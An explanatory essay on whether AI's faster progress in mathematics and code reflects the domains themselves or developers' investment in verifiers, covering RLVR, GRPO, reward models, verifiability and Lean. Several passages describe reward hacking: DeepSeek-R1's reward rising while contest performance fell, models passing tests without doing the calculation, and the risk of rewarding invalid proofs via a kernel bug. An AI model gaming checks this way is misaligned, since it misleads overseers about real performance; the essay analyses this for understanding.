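# Is AI's faster progress in mathematics and code due to the domains themselves or to where developers built verifiers?

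## What is a verifiable reward, and how does a model learn from one?

A verifiable reward is a training score computed by a fixed procedure, such as matching a model's answer with an answer key, running a program against tests, or checking a formal proof. AI developers have trained language models on such scores on a large scale since 2024, and the models have since improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where these scores are easiest to obtain. The intrinsic explanation is that mathematics and code lead because of features of those domains that no spending could give to others. The investment explanation is that they lead because people built the checking procedures, problem sets and surrounding software there first, and could do the same for other kinds of work if somebody paid for it. The two explanations lead to different forecasts of what AI will get good at next. Choosing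 between them requires some understanding of how rewards work in training and what they depend on.

### From predicting text to trial and error

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained only to predict text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a passage. Software generates text by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the passage and repeating. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers. On a hard problem, a base model might reach the right answer in one try out of ten, and reinforcement learning makes use of this variation between tries.

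Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, requires a set of questions and a verifier, which is any procedure that checks whether, or how far, a proposed answer is right. For each question, the model writes several attempts and the verifier scores them. Training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the text of the better attempts becomes a little more likely and the text of the worse ones a little less. Developers supply a way to check the end result but no worked solution. They generate anything from a few to hundreds of attempts per question, so much of the computing power goes into producing answers to score (Patel and AJ, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*).

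### One update in numbers

Several formulas turn scores into adjustments. A popular one in open research is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It amounts to marking on a curve. Each attempt receives a number, its advantage, that depends on how it did compared with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

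Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has and writes eight attempts. Two of them end in the correct answer, 24. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, or 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The software then raises the probability of the two correct attempts and lowers that of the six wrong ones, weighting each correct attempt three times as heavily as each wrong one.

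The size of each attempt's advantage depends on how hard the question is for the model. If a share p of the attempts succeeds, the formula gives each correct attempt an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). When one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. When seven succeed, they get +0.38 each and the one failure gets −2.65. Training therefore always gives more weight to an attempt with the rarer outcome, which is sensible because a rare success on a hard question is the most informative attempt in the group.

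In the simplest version, which *DeepSeekMath* calls outcome supervision, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. This is crude, because an attempt that arrives at 24 through two errors that cancel gets +1.73 on all its tokens, including the errors. The method relies on averaging over many questions, since sound steps turn up in correct attempts more often than unsound ones do.

Two mechanisms keep each update small. The software compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops giving credit once the ratio passes a set limit. With a limit of 20%, a token in a correct attempt that started at a probability of 0.20 gets no further credit for rising above 0.24. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set this penalty very low for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and replaced the reference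 copy every 400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits the penalty.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network to predict the reward that an unfinished attempt will eventually earn. That network is usually about as big as the model itself, and the prediction is hard because a long chain of reasoning may reverse its earlier conclusions near the end. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of a group of attempts at the same question. It needs more attempts per question because it scores each attempt only relative to the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

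Now suppose all eight attempts end in 24. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is zero. The formula would divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in its definition. Every advantage is then exactly zero. The same happens if all eight attempts are wrong. In both cases the model learns nothing from the reward, even though the developer used computation on eight attempts.

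Training questions therefore have to be hard for the model but still within its reach, and finding them takes work. Patel and AJ describe how Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of training its Qwen model, but needed filtering and repeated test runs to find pairs of the right difficulty. Yu and colleagues tried each of their training questions eight times on the starting model and kept only those where at least one attempt failed on something essential, which cut one collection from 38,870 questions to 9,551.

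A verifier also can't help with a question that the model never gets right. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about 1.6% of the time. The model can't learn from the other groups, because every attempt in them is wrong. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) analysed the procedure in a simplified setting and concluded that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. Some researchers go further and doubt that RLVR adds much that the base model lacked. Even the milder point matters for comparing domains, because RLVR needs both a verifier and a base model that sometimes succeeds.

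### Rewards learned from preferences

The GRPO formula does not require the reward to be exact. *DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a reward model, a second network trained to rate answers. GRPO and verifiable rewards are therefore separate ideas, which developers later combined.

Reward models were the usual source of rewards before RLVR. People choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and developers train the reward model to assign scores that fit those choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, Bradley–Terry predicts that a person will prefer the first about 73% of the time. Reward models are attractive because they cover a broad range of tasks, including those with no answer key, since people can still compare two condolence letters or two explanations of a mortgage.

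The score is a proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for the result one cares about, and training too far against it can make that result worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. The experiment used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, fitted proxy reward models to its preferences, and then trained language models against the proxies. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the distance according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

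DeepSeek met the same problem in a real training run. Its reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, compared by another language model instead of people. The engineers had each pair judged four times in random order, threw out near-ties, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers. Even so, a plot in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, falls. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training R1. The sister model R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, trained for 10,400 steps and was still improving late in the run.

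The two runs differ in too many ways to count as a controlled comparison, but there is good reason to expect the difference in their results. A reward model learns from a finite set of answers and will overrate some others, perhaps long or confident ones. The model being trained moves towards answers that score well, including the overrated ones, so the errors become more common as training goes on. An answer key is much less prone to error. It marks 18 wrong when the correct answer is 24, however fluent the response, and it applies the same standard throughout training.

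A unit test can still miss a bug, and a model can learn to pass the tests without writing good code. Even when the verifier makes no mistakes, a model can get better at the rewarded task and worse at others. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Tülu 3* when they loosened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The further the model drifted, the lower its average score across a broad set of tests tended to be. Yu and colleagues compared plain RLVR with a method that scores several criteria per answer, and found that plain RLVR overfit more late in training.

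### From Tülu 3 to the present

*Tülu 3* also introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Lambert and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, took the existing recipe for learning from human preferences and replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. They acknowledged that others had already trained models on answer matching in mathematics and on the results of running code. Their contribution was to make this approach part of training a general-purpose model. About half of their 29,946 prompts were school and competition mathematics. The other half were ordinary requests with a checkable constraint attached, and each kind of constraint had its own small checking program. None of the prompts were for code. The first training set to carry the RLVR label therefore already included verifiers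 that people had written for a task outside mathematics and code.

The gains were modest. In the version with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems. Even the largest improvements on constrained requests were small. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards, results on the word problems got worse and the averages became noisier.

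OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was a much larger effort. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, and that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. Those preferences fit the pattern of faster progress in mathematics and code, but the same post also reports uneven gains within science. On a set of graduate-level questions, o1 gained 33 percentage points over GPT-4o in physics and under 8 in biology. Both subjects can be marked equally well with an answer key, so ease of marking alone can't explain that gap. The cause is hard to investigate further because OpenAI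 published little about how the training worked, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted.

In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. To judge accuracy, a rule compared the final answer with the reference, or a compiler ran the submitted program on test cases. The format reward was mainly for putting the reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer as it did more checking and backtracking. DeepSeek estimated that the run cost about $202,000 in rented computing time, not counting the base model.

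DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

DeepSeek still had to do some work to build exact rewards. The programming contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their full test cases, so for 7,655 of their problems DeepSeek had a language model write programs to generate tests. It then used known correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and known incorrect ones to select tests that caught real mistakes. In mathematics, it left out proofs because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. The well-known gains in mathematics came from problems whose answer is a number or a short expression.

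R1's gains also varied within programming. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base, scored 1134 on the Codeforces rating scale, and R1 scored 2029. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on real software because the tests take a long time to run. Both kinds of programming can be checked with tests, so if DeepSeek is right, the difference in improvement came from the speed of the verifier and the amount of training.

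R1's reasoning and conversation scores followed a similar pattern. The training stage that concentrated on reasoning raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage, which included 400 steps of preference rewards, changed the AIME score by less than two points and raised the Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. Each reward seems to have improved roughly what it measured. But a language model grades Arena-Hard, and DeepSeek had used the Arena-Hard prompt format to build its helpfulness reward, so the last increase may partly reflect the similarity between the reward and the test.

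By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). In late 2026 the algorithm is routine, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits essentially all of its gains from this part of training to larger, more varied and more verifiable collections of tasks and training environments. A training environment is a set of tasks together with the software to attempt them in and a verifier that scores each attempt. Developers now also train agents that work through many steps before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. Rewards for these agents are sparse and hard to verify, and training can stall or collapse, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

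## What makes a task checkable, and which parts of that can be built?

In RLVR the verifier scores every attempt, so the method suits tasks where checking an answer takes much less effort than finding one. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. In Sudoku, a standard example, solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid by making sure that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. Other tasks have little or no asymmetry. The usual way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again. Some answers are much harder to check than to propose. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

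### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
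- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Most benchmarks lack the last property, a graded score, because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging over many problems to produce one.

Karpathy's *Verifiability*, which Willison quoted on 16 November 2025, presents the same idea in different terms. Karpathy argues that conventional software automates what a programmer can specify, while trained networks automate what somebody can verify, because a network can practise such a task. Practice requires a task to be resettable (a new attempt can start afresh), efficient (many attempts are feasible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). Only the last condition is about checking. A chess program can start a new game at any time, but a negotiator can't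 start again with a real client who has already heard the first offer. Even for a software bug, somebody has to build a copy of the project that returns to the same state before each attempt. Karpathy therefore expected a "jagged" frontier, with fast progress in mathematics, code and puzzles and slower progress in creative and strategic work.

### What an answer key adds

Wei thinks work done beforehand can make a task easier to check, sometimes far easier. An answer key makes it trivial to grade a competition problem, and a good set of test cases does the same for a program. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers, but somebody still has to look up the obscure names.

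Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems whose solutions can be checked directly from problems that need "privileged information", such as an answer key. Competition mathematics is mostly in the second group. The answer to the earlier question of how many divisors 360 has is 24, but nothing about that number shows that it is correct. Checking it without a key means factoring 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiplying 4 × 3 × 2, which is the same as solving the problem. So such questions were easier to check than to solve, and therefore useful for training, largely because people had already worked out the answers.

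Answer keys are also limited to problems that someone has already solved, so developers have to hope that skills learned on those problems carry over to new ones. When a program can check answers directly, as with a Sudoku grid, developers can search for new answers straight away. Google's AlphaEvolve does this by generating candidate solutions, scoring them and building on the best. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, even if nobody knows the best one.

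*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested how well language models judge their own solutions and those of other models. Sudoku, 3SAT (a type of logic problem), grade-school word problems and AIME questions were all easy to check relative to how well models solved them. The AIME result is some evidence against Kim's view of competition mathematics, although some models may have been trained on similar questions. Kim also accepts that a written derivation gives a checker more to examine than an answer alone.

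The same paper contrasts Sudoku with multiplying two matrices, where checking offers no comparable shortcut. A smaller shortcut is to multiply the claimed product by a random vector of zeros and ones, multiply the same vector by the two original matrices in turn, and compare the results. This takes far less work than redoing the multiplication and exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so ten repetitions miss an error less than once in a thousand. How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one can therefore depend on whether someone has thought of a clever check.

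Outside mathematics, too, checking an answer can take less work than finding it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls, such as web searches, that models needed to answer difficult research questions and to verify proposed answers. Verification needed fewer calls on most tasks, and the difference grew as the questions got harder.

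### How far to trust the law

Verifier's law is an informal generalisation, and "proportional" can't be taken literally because nobody has defined a unit of verifiability. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But Wei also observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. This creates a serious selection problem, because testing the law requires many hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, and the popular ones include very few.

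A more systematic survey, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It studied 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated or close to it, meaning that the best models' scores were too similar to separate reliably. Saturation was about as common among the 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers as among the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice. This is not clear evidence against Wei, because open-ended answers can still be checkable, as computer programs are, and the survey excluded benchmarks with ambiguous scoring.

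Benchmarks also attract investment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarks in *Grant Sanderson* (2026) that a benchmark and a training environment are fundamentally the same thing. Once a skill has a good test, developers can train on similar tasks, and they have a commercial reason to do so because customers compare scores. We would therefore also expect models to have solved the checkable benchmarks first if the investment explanation were correct.

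In *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Alperen Keles (2025) gives the factoring of large numbers into primes as a counterexample. A proposed answer is easy to check by multiplying the factors and confirming that they are prime. But the check doesn't show how close a wrong answer is, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Two chess games or two programs, by contrast, can be compared even when neither is perfect. Keles therefore proposes "verifiable progress" as the real limit. He overstates how little is known about factoring, since some algorithms are far better than brute force, but no publicly known algorithm is efficient for very large numbers.

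Wei could reply that the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and that his list already includes continuous reward. This defends the law but makes it somewhat less useful, since often the only way to find out that a task is solvable is to solve it. Averaging over many problems doesn't help either if the model fails all of them.

Whether a task looks checkable can depend on the model attempting it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year span. The oldest models produced nothing close enough to a solution for any check to score, and someone judging the task then could easily have called it unverifiable.

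### Four meanings of "verifiable"

Much of the confusion comes from using "checkable" for four things that money affects differently: whether a right answer exists, how long it takes to become known, how much each check costs, and how often the check is wrong.

**Whether a right answer exists.** Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, sets artistic tasks aside altogether because judgements of a poem or painting rest on social norms and personal feeling. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses a similar idea mathematically. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) the amount of that uncertainty that the request removes. The "reliability ceiling" is then

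R* = I(X;Y) ÷ H(Y)

and no model can exceed it, whatever its size. Suppose there are four equally likely outputs, which is two bits of uncertainty, and the request narrows them to two. One bit remains, so the ceiling is 0.5. If the client prefers one of the two and forgot to mention it, a question would close the gap. If the choice depends on taste that has no settled value, nothing can close it. Majumdar puts formal proofs and fully specified code at a ceiling of 1, medical diagnosis among the tasks where more information could in principle raise the ceiling to 1, and creative writing among those with a permanent gap.

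This is the purest form of the intrinsic explanation, and it clearly has some merit. But the ceiling measures whether the request determines the answer, not whether anyone can find or check it. Factoring, for example, has a ceiling of 1 even when the number is too large for anyone to factor. Majumdar's supporting data, which use the saturation measure developed by Akhtar and colleagues, show the best scores on most writing benchmarks bunching well below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues warn that bunching at a low score may instead reflect the limits of current models or faults in the test. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, some tests reject software fixes that work.

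Developers can pay people to supply missing context or to agree on a standard for judging poems, but this doesn't create a fact about which poem is best. If people agree on a standard, the model learns to satisfy it, which may be good enough for a commercial product. Software needs some agreement of this kind too. Keles points out that two people would not write exactly the same tests for the same system, because somebody has to decide what the system ought to do.

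**Tasks differ in how long they take to check.** *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that chemists could synthesise thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Some questions in pure mathematics are also slow to answer. Dwarkesh Patel suggests that it took about a century to establish how useful group theory was, although a mathematician can check a proof in group theory without waiting for that answer.

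Spending more does little to shorten this kind of delay. A diet trial with 10,000 participants gives a more precise result than one with 100, but measuring a five-year outcome still takes five years. Developers can avoid the wait by buying old records in which the outcome is already known, or shorten it by measuring a proxy after a few weeks, with a greater risk of error.

Developers can greatly reduce the cost of each check by spending money up front, provided that most of the work can happen before the attempts exist. Suppose a test suite costs $10,000 to write and developers use it on 100,000 attempts. That comes to 10 cents an attempt, plus the computing time to run the tests. Paying an expert $50 to grade each attempt would cost $5 million. The test suite becomes cheaper after about 200 attempts.

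An expert can judge an essay only after the model has written it, so the expert's work grows with the number of attempts. A test suite can be reused for each new attempt. To check essays in a similar way, developers have to put some of the expert's judgement into a reusable form, and they may lose part of it in the process.

Even a small verifier error rate can matter a great deal when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems it attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 100 correct answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model solved half the problems, about 95% of the answers accepted by the same verifier would be correct.

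A verifier like this can still be useful for training if its mistakes are random. A correct attempt always earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.05 on average, so over enough attempts the updates favour correct answers. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the 495 wrongly accepted programs all return the expected test outputs without doing the calculation, that shortcut earns the reward every time, and the model is rewarded for it nearly five times for each real solution.

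Developers can reduce errors by paying for more tests or a second check. If the second check also accepts 5% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only about 25 wrong attempts pass both and the share of correct answers rises to 80%. If both checks miss the same mistakes, the share stays at 17% despite the extra expense.

### Where theory guarantees a cheap check

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives one form of asymmetry an exact definition. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In 3SAT, the input is a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the question is whether any choice of values satisfies them all. With 50 variables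 there are 2⁵⁰ choices, about a million billion, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

Checking a solution provably takes little computation, but the difficulty of finding one is still a conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, which nearly all experts believe. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), describes as a traditional warm-up for P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar-looking quantities computed from a grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, while the determinant needs far fewer.

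Few real tasks come with a guarantee like the one for 3SAT. The theory of NP covers only tasks that already have an exact rule for what counts as a solution, which a program can apply immediately and without error. Nobody has such a rule for deciding whether a legal brief is persuasive or a business strategy is sound.

Even when the rule is exact, the guarantee covers only evidence for a "yes" answer. Demonstrating an attack proves that a program has a security hole. Showing that the program has no holes requires covering every possible input, and a test suite can only sample those. A proof checked in Lean can cover them all, but somebody must first define "secure" precisely and then find the proof.

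The theory also describes how the required computation grows with problem size, usually in the worst case. It gives no guarantee about a single 9 × 9 Sudoku, and developers can't use it to predict whether a language model will learn from its failures. The early gains from RLVR came more from answer keys and tests than from any theorem about NP.

### What each explanation predicts

The view that AI's faster progress is due to the domains themselves is strongest for tasks that have no right answer or whose results take a long time to arrive. It is weakest for tasks that are hard to check only because of the cost. Both this view and the view that progress depends on where developers built verifiers predict that AI will do best where good verifiers already exist, so the current lead of mathematics and code doesn't favor either one. They make different predictions about what would happen if developers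 changed where they spend money.

If the domains themselves explain the faster progress, spending as much on marketing or legal strategy as on code would still produce smaller gains. Models would improve on whatever quick measure developers chose as a reward, but clients and courts would see much less improvement. Progress within mathematics should also be uneven, and slower on questions no program can answer, such as which new concepts are worth developing.

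If the investment explanation is right, AI should progress where developers build verifiers, even in fields that now look unpromising, and lag on checkable work where nobody has built them. DeepSeek-R1's large gain on programming contests and small gain on real software bugs fit this prediction. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy has also moved some way towards this view, stressing in 2026 how much depends on what laboratories put into training.

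User interfaces would make a good test case. They are code, but Keles's *Verifiability is the Limit* describes testing them as a problem that programmers have failed to solve in 30 years. If the investment explanation is right, models should improve quickly at interface work once somebody builds good tests. If the intrinsic explanation is right, they should improve at making buttons work but remain weaker at making a page pleasant to use.

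The two explanations are harder to tell apart when a verifier is possible but expensive. If a verifier for some field cost a thousand times as much as one for code, the investment explanation would be right in principle, yet progress in that field might lag for many years, as the intrinsic explanation predicts.

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where else developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how far gains in those areas spill over into other tasks. A large spillover would complicate both explanations. If training on mathematics made models much better at writing essays, for example, essays would improve without a verifier of their own.

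## How much of the checkability of mathematics had to be built?

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it had no easy way to tell whether they were correct. A computer can check a proof step by step, but only if someone writes it in a formal language, where every symbol has an exact meaning. Programs that do this checking are called proof assistants, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians.

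An answer key covers only problems that somebody has already solved, but a formal proof contains everything the checker needs. Developers can therefore give a model a problem that nobody has solved and still score its attempts exactly.

### A very short theorem

In most programming languages each value has a type. The type of 7 is "whole number", the type of "seven" is "text", and the software won't run a program that multiplies one by the other. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. Each statement is a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. To prove a theorem, a mathematician writes an expression, or "term", whose type is the theorem. A false statement is a type with no values, so nobody can write a proof of it.

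This complete example is adapted from the Wikipedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line states that, for any two propositions p and q, "p and q" implies "q and p". In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. The second line is a function that takes such a pair, names its halves a and b, and returns them in the opposite order.

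To check the theorem, Lean works out the type of that function. Since a is a proof of p and b is a proof of q, the pair ⟨b, a⟩ is a proof of "q and p", as the first line requires. If the pair were ⟨a, b⟩ instead, Lean would find a proof of p where it needed a proof of q, and reject the theorem. The check doesn't depend on what p and q are about. Claims about all numbers work in much the same way. The proof is a function that takes any number n and returns a proof of the claim for n.

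People usually write long proofs using tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. After each command, Lean displays what remains to be proved. For the theorem above, one tactic splits the goal into two halves and two more prove them. A more powerful tactic, "grind", proves the whole theorem by itself. Tactics can be complicated and even faulty without making the result unsafe, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished term. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it with other software.

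Checking a formal proof is fast as well as strict. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one recent kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Formal proof has all of Wei's five properties of a verifiable task except a graded score, since a proof with one gap scores the same as a blank page.

Some of the checkability of mathematics is intrinsic. Mathematicians agree on a small set of rules of reasoning, and a machine can apply them without judgement. No amount of money could produce such rules for deciding whether a eulogy is moving. But the rules alone don't give developers a training reward. For that, somebody has to design a formal language, program the checker, define the objects that mathematicians study and write the statements to be proved.

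### The checker itself took work

Lean's kernel is the one program that has to be right, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers generated by a simple rule. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains that the proof exploited a missing check, without which the kernel could accept a contradiction. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the proof too, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

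A model trained against a faulty kernel could be rewarded for invalid proofs, a form of reward hacking. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. Breitner was still worried enough to spend part of a sabbatical on a better checker, called con-leche. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the program under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. Because a compiler bug could still cause errors, Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language. Lean has included both versions since October 2026.

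### Where the library came from

De Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates its introduction to 2013. Mathematicians began Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, in 2017. A new proof assistant contains almost no mathematics. Someone has to define whole numbers, multiplication and divisibility before anyone can state a theorem about primes, and has to prove a great many routine facts about them before anyone can prove much. By 2025 Mathlib held more than 200,000 theorems in about two million lines of code. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as the main reason for choosing Lean.

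Several hundred people have contributed to Mathlib, most of them without pay. The Xena Project, which Kevin Buzzard runs at Imperial College London, describes Mathlib as the work of volunteers, and one of the project's goals was to cover the main results of Imperial's undergraduate courses in pure mathematics. Two public funders, the European Research Council and Britain's EPSRC, supported individual mathematicians. The Lean FRO, a non-profit set up in 2023, employs developers to work on Lean itself. According to Lean's timeline, the Mathlib Initiative, a separate organisation that supports the library, launched in September 2025, well after AI companies had started to use Mathlib.

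The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis shows how informal this process could be. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It says that every input where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 2023 a contributor added some properties of the zeta function to mathlib and, according to the description of the change, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, also included a statement of the hypothesis "just for fun".

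The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, but those lines need a definition of the zeta function. The infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the zeros lie elsewhere. Mathlib's contributors therefore had to extend the function to the rest of the complex plane and prove that the extension behaves properly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes this work, which also produced a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions.

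Work of this kind accumulates unusually well. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that once a result is in the library, others can use it without understanding its proof, because Lean checks that they apply it correctly. Law and marketing have no obvious equivalent, since a rubric written carefully for one task may be of little use for the next. This slightly complicates the investment explanation, because the effort people put into building the library yielded so much partly due to the nature of mathematics.

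### What formalisation costs

The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, illustrates how much work checking a proof used to take. Referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's proof and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. The formal verification that followed took about a decade (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026, *LEAP*).

Mathlib made later projects faster, but they still took a lot of work. In December 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because the argument was so intricate that he was not entirely sure of it. This became the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led a group of volunteers who formalised the hardest part in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. They spent much of the extra year formalising background theory that Mathlib lacked.

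Fermat's Last Theorem is a larger case. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard received £1 million over five years to work on it. He promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, while adding modern number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide to the proof for human readers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalised a complete proof in 11 days. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), in which Buzzard describes checking the result, gives the proof's length as 13.4 million lines. The proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. It covers prime exponents from 17 up, and an earlier formalisation by four mathematicians covers the smaller ones. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

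The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary version. Formal proofs are longer because mathematicians leave out whatever their readers can fill in. If a paper divides both sides of an equation by x − 1, the formal version needs a proof that x is not 1. In 2000, Freek Wiedijk compared some older formalisations with their sources and found a factor of about four after compressing both texts. The QED manifesto of 1993, quoted in *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, estimated that experts could formalise mathematics in no more than ten times the time needed to write it out.

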